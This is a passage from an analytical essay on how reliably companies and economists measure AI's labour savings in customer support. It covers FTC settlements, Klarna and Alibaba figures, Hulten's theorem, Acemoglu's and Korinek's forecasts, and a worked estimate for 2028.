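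Air AI settled with the FTC in March 2026. The proposed order includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC suspended most of it because the company and its owners could not pay. They would have to pay $50,000, a fifth of the largest loss the FTC described for a single buyer. The order would also ban them from selling business opportunities. It takes effect when a judge signs it.

The FTC's complaint included a charge that Air AI had misrepresented how well its services worked, but most of it concerned promised earnings and refunds. The settlement therefore provides little evidence about how many calls the software could handle.

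An earlier FTC case, against DoNotPay, dealt more directly with evidence. DoNotPay sold a chatbot as a substitute for a lawyer. The FTC alleged that the company employed no lawyers and had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Companies that claim their support bot is as good as a human agent make a similar comparison.

Enforcement cases about productivity figures seem to be rare. Of these three, only Presto's depended on a measured rate, and none tested a claim about hours or money saved. DLA Piper reads the Air AI case as a sign that the FTC is paying more attention to AI tools sold to cut staff, so more cases may follow.

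Still, the law isn't designed to catch most inflated productivity figures. The SEC protects investors and the FTC protects customers, so neither protects an economic forecaster or a minister who relies on a company's figure without having bought its shares or product. An estimate such as "the work of 700 agents" would also be hard to prove false, because the company can choose among several reasonable ways to calculate it. The absence of a case against a company is therefore very weak evidence that its figures are right.

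### What a trustworthy figure must state

Readers could judge most claims about AI in customer support if companies published six things with them:

1. Which contacts the figure covers.
2. What counts as resolved, and whether the rule changed during the period.
3. How many days the company waited for the customer to come back, and whether it looked for repeat contacts by phone and email as well as in the original chat.
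4. Who handled similar contacts without the AI in the same weeks, and how the company chose them.
5. How much human work remains, including supervisors, agents who take over and anyone working for a supplier or vendor.
6. Who checked the figure, and whether they saw the underlying records or only the company's summary.

The fifth item would have exposed Presto's claim immediately, even if the company had kept its definition of "non-intervention".

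Klarna's claim that its bot cut repeat inquiries by 25% is a good one to test against the list. CX Network's *Klarna closer to IPO as AI and automation boost pays off* treated the claim as a sign that the bot solved a high share of problems at first contact, but Klarna had published only the drop in repeat inquiries, not the first-contact rate.

The table compares Klarna's claim with the trial of Alibaba's supervised support bot.

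| | Klarna's 25% drop in repeat inquiries | Alibaba's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts covered | 2.3 million bot chats in the first month, but unclear whether the drop applies to these or to all chats | 680,676 chats, with separate results for those suitable for the bot |
| Definition of resolved | Not stated | No single rule; reports repeat contacts and ratings separately from the chats the bot finished alone |
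| Repeat-contact window | Not stated | Seven days |
| Comparison | An earlier period, without dates | 345 randomly assigned agents without the bot |
| Human work remaining | Not stated | Agents took over 65% of the bot's chats; time spent watching the bot not separated out |
| Who checked | Nobody named | Five researchers, one of them an Alibaba employee |

The trial also lacks data on how long agents spent watching the bot, so nobody can work out how much labour it saved. The researchers relied on Alibaba's software to decide which chats were suitable and on Alibaba's records of who came back. A reader who completely distrusted the company would have to distrust the study too, but could at least see where an error might have entered, which Klarna's claim doesn't allow.

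Klarna could fill in most of its column with one paragraph, because it already has the dates, the counting rule and the number of chats that agents took over. It would not need to reveal what it pays its suppliers.

An outside check would cost more but is feasible. Auditors already review non-financial figures. The 2025 annual report of Klarna Holding AB, a company within the group, includes a sustainability statement of more than 100 pages, and Klarna had its auditor give "limited assurance" on it. In this type of review, which is lighter than an audit, the auditor reports whether anything suggests that the information is materially wrong. An auditor could do the same for a repeat contact rate by drawing a few hundred chats at random and looking for each customer in the phone and email records.

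## From call centre results to forecasts of AI's economic effect

Economists who forecast AI's effect on the whole economy need to know how much labour it saves on a typical task, and few workplaces have measured this carefully. Several forecasts therefore rely on the study in which an assist tool helped a software company's agents solve about 14% more problems per hour. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) used it to estimate that AI would make the US economy about 0.66% more productive over ten years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) still cites it, but the call centre figure explains very little of the range in that paper's scenarios, which put US output in 2030 anywhere from 1.6% to 32% higher than it would be without AI.

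### Hulten's theorem

Most of these forecasts use a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If a technology makes part of the economy cheaper to run, the gain for the whole economy is roughly the size of that part multiplied by the saving within it:

**gain in total productivity ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving**

Total productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from its labour and capital combined. If AI saves different amounts on different tasks, the forecaster multiplies each task's share of total spending by the saving on that task and adds up the results.

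For example, a retailer that spends 4% of its budget on customer support and cuts that cost by 10% lowers its total costs by 0.4%. It can sell the same goods with 0.4% fewer resources, and the rest of the economy can use what the retailer no longer needs.

The theorem assumes that prices reflect costs and that the changes are small. If AI makes a task very cheap, the task's share of spending usually shrinks, so further savings on it matter less and the remaining work limits the overall gain. The theorem ignores this effect, but the error is minor for changes of the size most forecasters discuss. In one scenario from Korinek and colleagues, the simple multiplication gives a gain of 3.2% and the exact solution gives 2.9%.

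The theorem implies only a small gain from AI in customer support alone. About 2.6 million Americans did this work in May 2025, by the official count. At the median wage of $21.53 an hour, they earn roughly $115 billion a year, or 0.4% of a $30 trillion economy. If AI did all of their work at no cost, total productivity would rise by about 0.4%, or a little more after counting benefits and offices. The call centre figure matters to forecasters mainly because they use it to estimate gains in other work, such as writing reports and processing invoices.

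### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached 0.66% in four steps:

1. **Tasks that AI could affect.** An earlier study had asked GPT-4 to rate more than 19,000 work tasks. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed if AI could affect more than half of the activities in it. Weighted by wages, exposed tasks make up about 20% of the economy.
2. **Tasks worth changing within ten years.** A study of computer vision, software that interprets images, found that companies could profitably automate 23% of the tasks exposed to it in that time. Acemoglu applied the same percentage to all exposed tasks, which gives 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6% of the economy.
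3. **Labour saved on each task.** He averaged the 14% from the call centre study with 40% from an experiment in which people wrote short business documents with ChatGPT. The average is 27%.
4. **Labour's share of the cost.** In the industries that do these tasks, wages account for 53.5% of the cost, so a 27% saving in labour cuts the whole cost by 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.06 percentage points a year. Companies would also invest more as they became more productive, so Acemoglu puts the GDP gain higher, at 1.16%.

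He then lowers the estimate, because AI has more trouble learning tasks that have no clear measure of success. He classifies about 27% of the exposed work as hard in this sense and assumes that AI would save 7% of the labour on it. He chooses 7%, half the call centre figure, because he expects many hard tasks to be more difficult for AI than the simpler customer service work. This reduces the estimate to 0.53%. He therefore uses the call centre study in this version both as a measurement and as the basis of a guess about work that nobody had tested.

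Customer support can include both easy and hard tasks under Acemoglu's classification. His list of verbs that mark easy tasks includes "resolve", while "diagnose" and "advise" mark hard ones, and an agent might do all three in one chat.

The 23% is the weakest input because it comes from software that interprets images, while most of the exposed tasks involve language. Acemoglu calls the extrapolation "not an innocuous step" and says he had no other source. Raising the figure to 30% would lift the ten-year gain to about 0.9%, and the gain would be 2.9% if companies used AI on every exposed task.

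### Replacing the call centre figure

The table shows how Acemoglu's forecast changes when another customer support figure replaces the 14% and everything else stays the same. The 3.2% is the cut in average chat length with Alibaba's supervised support bot. A hasty reader might take the two-thirds from L'Oréal's 64% cut in handling time, or from Klarna's claim about its share of chats.

| Saving used for customer support | Average with the writing experiment | Ten-year gain | Ten-year gain, allowing for hard tasks |
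|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 21.6% | 0.53% | 0.40% |
| 14% (Acemoglu) | 27% | 0.66% | 0.53% |
| Two-thirds | 53.3% | 1.31% | 1.18% |

The largest customer support figure is about 20 times the smallest, but the forecast only rises by a factor of 2.5.

These substitutions are only illustrations, since neither shorter chats nor a bot's share of chats measures savings in labour cost. Even the 14% has to be converted into time saved, because an agent who solves 14% more problems per hour spends 12% less time on each one. This conversion lowers Acemoglu's 0.66% estimate to 0.64%.

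The forecast also looks more stable than it is, because the writing experiment makes up half of the average and accounts for most of the saving. That experiment gave people tasks designed to take 20 to 30 minutes, outside their normal jobs. If the forecast uses only evidence from real workplaces, and so excludes that experiment, it is 0.34% with the 14% customer support figure, 0.08% with 3.2% and 1.64% with two-thirds, a twentyfold range.

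The forecasts multiply their inputs, so doubling any input doubles the result, and the input with the widest plausible range matters most. Labour's share of costs hardly matters, because the forecasts in this section all put it between 53.5% and 64%. The share of work affected and the saving per task both vary several-fold, so both matter. Acemoglu, however, writes that only a larger share of affected tasks would make a sizable difference to his result.

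The forecaster also has to match the saving to the share it is multiplied by. The effect of using a tool, such as the 4.1% at Alibaba, has to be multiplied by how often people use it, while the effect of having access to it, such as the 1.1%, already includes how often they do. The 14% is an effect of access, so a model that also discounts for how often people use AI will understate the gain if it uses that figure unadjusted.

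### Larger estimates

In November 2025 Anthropic used its chatbot, Claude, to estimate the time AI saved per task in 100,000 of its users' conversations. Claude judged that the tasks would have taken a professional about 90 minutes on average without AI, and by this measure AI cut the time by about 80%. On that estimate, if every American workplace adopted current models over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year and total productivity by about 1.1% a year, roughly 17 times the rate in Acemoglu's forecast.

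Part of the difference is that Anthropic assumes universal adoption. The 80% figure is also measured inside conversations, like the 64.6% cut in the chats that Alibaba's bot finished alone. Anthropic acknowledges that this leaves out the time people spend afterwards checking and correcting Claude's work. People also probably bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well. Anthropic notes that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and that some found AI slowed people down.

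Two months later, Anthropic cut the forecast to between 1.0% and 1.2% a year to account for failed tasks, The Decoder reported. Among tasks submitted through its developer interface, Claude succeeded at about 60% of those under an hour and about 45% of those over five hours. The longest tasks offer the largest savings, so ignoring failures inflates the part of the estimate that contributes most.

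Korinek and colleagues, whose paper Anthropic's research institute published, assume smaller savings, based partly on trials that include the call centre study. They split the share of the economy affected into two parts, the tasks AI can help with and the share of that work people actually use it for.

| Scenario for 2030 | Tasks AI affects | Use within those tasks | Cost saving where used | Gain in total productivity | Gain in GDP |
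|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3.1% | 8.3% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 13.4% | 32.4% |

The savings in the table are converted from the paper's logarithmic scale. From the modest to the extreme scenario, the saving per task roughly doubles, while the share of all work done with AI rises from 4% to 30%. The modest scenario uses almost the same inputs as Acemoglu and gets almost the same gain in total productivity, but by 2030 instead of over ten years. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

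Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's framework with newer studies of businesses that have adopted AI. Korinek and colleagues place its result near their "substantial" scenario, so economists using the same framework can reach very different estimates.

The largest estimate built on this formula comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which uses experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks to project the effect of better models. It replaces Acemoglu's 27% with 175.1% and multiplies it by a 19.9% share of tasks and a 57% labour share, for a total gain of about 20%. The 175.1% can't be a cut in cost, since a cost can't fall by more than 100%. If it is a rise in output per hour, the time per task falls by 64%, and the same multiplication gives about 7%. The calculation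 also omits Acemoglu's 23%, so it assumes that companies will use AI on every exposed task.

Some critics think the formula leaves out the most important gains. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI could double productivity growth by making research and development more productive, and that Acemoglu doesn't count this. Korinek and colleagues include research in their model and find that it adds well under 1% to productivity by 2030 even in the extreme scenario, because researchers still depend on physical work such as experiments. They consider this a lower bound, since the model omits some of the ways AI could speed up its own development. Trials in customer support can't settle this disagreement because they don't measure AI's effect on research.

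### Gains that arrive late

A new technology can lower measured productivity before raising it, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a company with 100 support agents has five of them spend a year writing procedures for a bot and connecting it to customer records instead of answering chats. The company pays for the same hours but answers fewer customers, so its productivity falls by 5%. The procedures are an investment, but official statistics mostly don't count them as output. If the bot later handles a fifth of the work, productivity rises well above where it started.

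Acemoglu treats the J-curve as a reason to think his own estimate is too high. He cites a prediction that the flat part of the curve lasts at least 20 years for digital technologies, which would put most of the gain outside his ten-year window. More optimistic economists use the same curve to explain how weak gains today can be followed by large ones later. Both views can be right, because the large gains could come after the ten years Acemoglu covers.

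The trials in customer support mostly measured the early period, before any gains from reorganising work. Alibaba's four-week test of its assist tool, for instance, was too short to show a gain that depended on new procedures or different staffing. Users also seem to improve with practice. Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for longer were more likely to get a successful answer, although people who do badly with it may also be more likely to stop using it.

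In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly that transformation happens. In terms of Hulten's theorem, they expect the share of work affected to grow more slowly than the saving AI could offer on each task. They contrast this with the view that a sufficiently capable AI would remove the obstacles to change by itself.

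In customer support, a better model could write a company's missing procedures and help connect its databases. But managers would still have to decide how large a refund a bot may approve, and they will probably raise that limit only as they see fewer mistakes, which takes time even if the model is already good enough.

Accounts from executives also suggest that companies are slow to reorganise. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, writes that most haven't worked out what to do after buying AI tools for their workers. Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, reports that in almost every company a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, without a company-wide boom. These are managers' impressions with no comparison group, so the multiples deserve the same caution as Klarna's figures.

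Hulten's theorem shows why a company's overall productivity could barely change even if its claims of large gains in some teams are accurate. If those teams do 1% of the company's work and become ten times as fast, the company saves 0.9% of its labour. If they become a hundred times as fast, it saves 0.99%. The company would gain far more from a modest improvement across the rest of its workforce.

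### What US productivity statistics can show

If AI were already having a large effect, it might appear in official figures for output per hour. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that productivity in American businesses outside farming had grown at an annual rate of 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025. The rate for the first quarter of 2026 was 0.3%, revised from a preliminary 0.8%, according to Quartz (2026). AI's effect did not change that much in six months, so other factors clearly dominate the quarterly figures.

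Averages over several years are steadier, but the Bureau revises those too. In March it raised average growth for the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, mainly because people had worked fewer hours than it first estimated. That 0.2 percentage point revision is three times the yearly gain in Acemoglu's forecast.

Korinek and colleagues' inputs for mid-2026 imply that any effect on productivity so far should be hard to see. They estimate that AI affects 14% of the economy's tasks and that people use it for about 10% of the work within them, so AI is involved in about 1.4% of all work. With their lowest figure for the saving per task, total productivity would be about 0.25% higher than without AI, or roughly 0.1 percentage points a year since their 2024 starting point.

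The figures don't yet show whether the pessimists or the optimists are right. The three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 adoption figures, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. Several strong quarters before then could come from an investment boom, and several weak ones would fit the J-curve.

### Old trials and new models

The call centre study tested a tool that ran on a 2020 model, and Alibaba's trials used systems from 2023 and 2024. Models have improved greatly since. Mollick points out that a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, although betting markets had forecast a proof in 2035. Forecasters who use the old trials without adjusting them therefore assume that these advances make no difference to the saving on an ordinary task.

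*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), an earlier experiment with translators, argues that the call centre and writing studies would show much larger effects if researchers repeated them with the best models. This is likely for writing, where the model produces most of the finished work. It is less clear for customer support, partly because the paper's own projection allows other tasks to benefit less from larger models than translation does.

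Upgrades in customer support and related work have had mixed results. T-Tech's new bot did much better than its scripted one, but the company's own small model did almost as well as GPT-5.5. Better AI callers hardly changed the total the Chinese consumer lender collected.

Evidence about adoption also goes out of date. Acemoglu supported his expectation of slow adoption with an estimate that fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019. By late 2025, 18% of firms were using it, according to census figures that Korinek and colleagues cite. Firms can use AI without investing in it, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but adoption has moved faster than the 2019 figure would suggest.

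A forecaster should adjust each input separately rather than multiply an old result by some measure of model progress, because the inputs improve at different speeds. The saving per contact can rise as soon as a company installs a better model. The share of contacts a bot may attempt depends on managers, regulators and the software that connects the bot to company records. Customers' willingness to deal with a bot may change more slowly still, since most want to be able to reach a person.

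### A worked forecast for customer support

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how much less human labour American customer support will need in May 2028 than it would without generative AI. A company claim, the trials and the employment records each help answer only part of this question.

1. **Start with the trials.** Alibaba's assist tool cut chat time by 1.1% and its support bot by 3.2%. The software company's gain of 15% in resolutions per hour is equivalent to 13% less time per problem. The average is about 6%.
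2. **Discount the company claim.** Klarna's chief executive implied a reduction of about 23% in the number of agents it needed, without a comparison group. Two trials show how much a comparison group can change such a figure. A simple before-and-after calculation would have shown a 25% gain at the software company instead of 14%, and a 5% cut in chat length at Alibaba instead of 1.1%. The measured effects were 55% and 22% of the simple ones. Applying the same discounts to Klarna gives a saving of between 5% and 13%, so the forecaster might use 9%.
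3. **Combine them.** Giving the trials twice the weight of the company claim, because they had comparison groups, produces a saving of 7% at a company that uses AI.
4. **Allow for better systems.** T-Tech's 2026 bot cut agents' time per customer by 30% compared with its old bot, but on one simple topic. Doubling the estimate to 14% is a reasonable guess for a company's whole support operation in 2028.
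5. **Allow for adoption.** If companies using AI to this extent handle half of American support work by then, the national saving is 7%.

Employment records provide a check on this answer. The official count of customer service representatives fell by about 10% between May 2023 and May 2025. If it keeps falling by 4.8% a year, it will be 22% below its 2023 level by May 2028. A 7% saving from AI would then explain about a third of the fall, and offshoring, older self-service systems and other causes would explain the rest.

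This check can't confirm the 7%, because nobody knows how large those other causes are or how many contacts customers will make. It is more useful for catching estimates that are far too high. If every company cut its need for agents by the 44% that Salesforce reported, AI alone would remove twice as many jobs as the whole projected decline, unless support contacts grew very quickly.

The weights in step 3 matter little. Giving the company claim twice the weight of the trials would raise the final answer only from 7% to 8%. The allowance for better systems matters much more. The answer is 3.5% if newer AI saves no more than the systems in the trials, and 14% if it saves four times as much. Halving the assumed adoption would also halve the answer. The forecaster would therefore learn more from a new trial of a current support bot, and from a count of how many contacts companies let such bots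 attempt, than from more debate over how far to trust Klarna.

A 7% saving would equal the work of about 180,000 of the agents in the 2025 count. By Hulten's theorem, it would raise total US productivity by about 0.03%.
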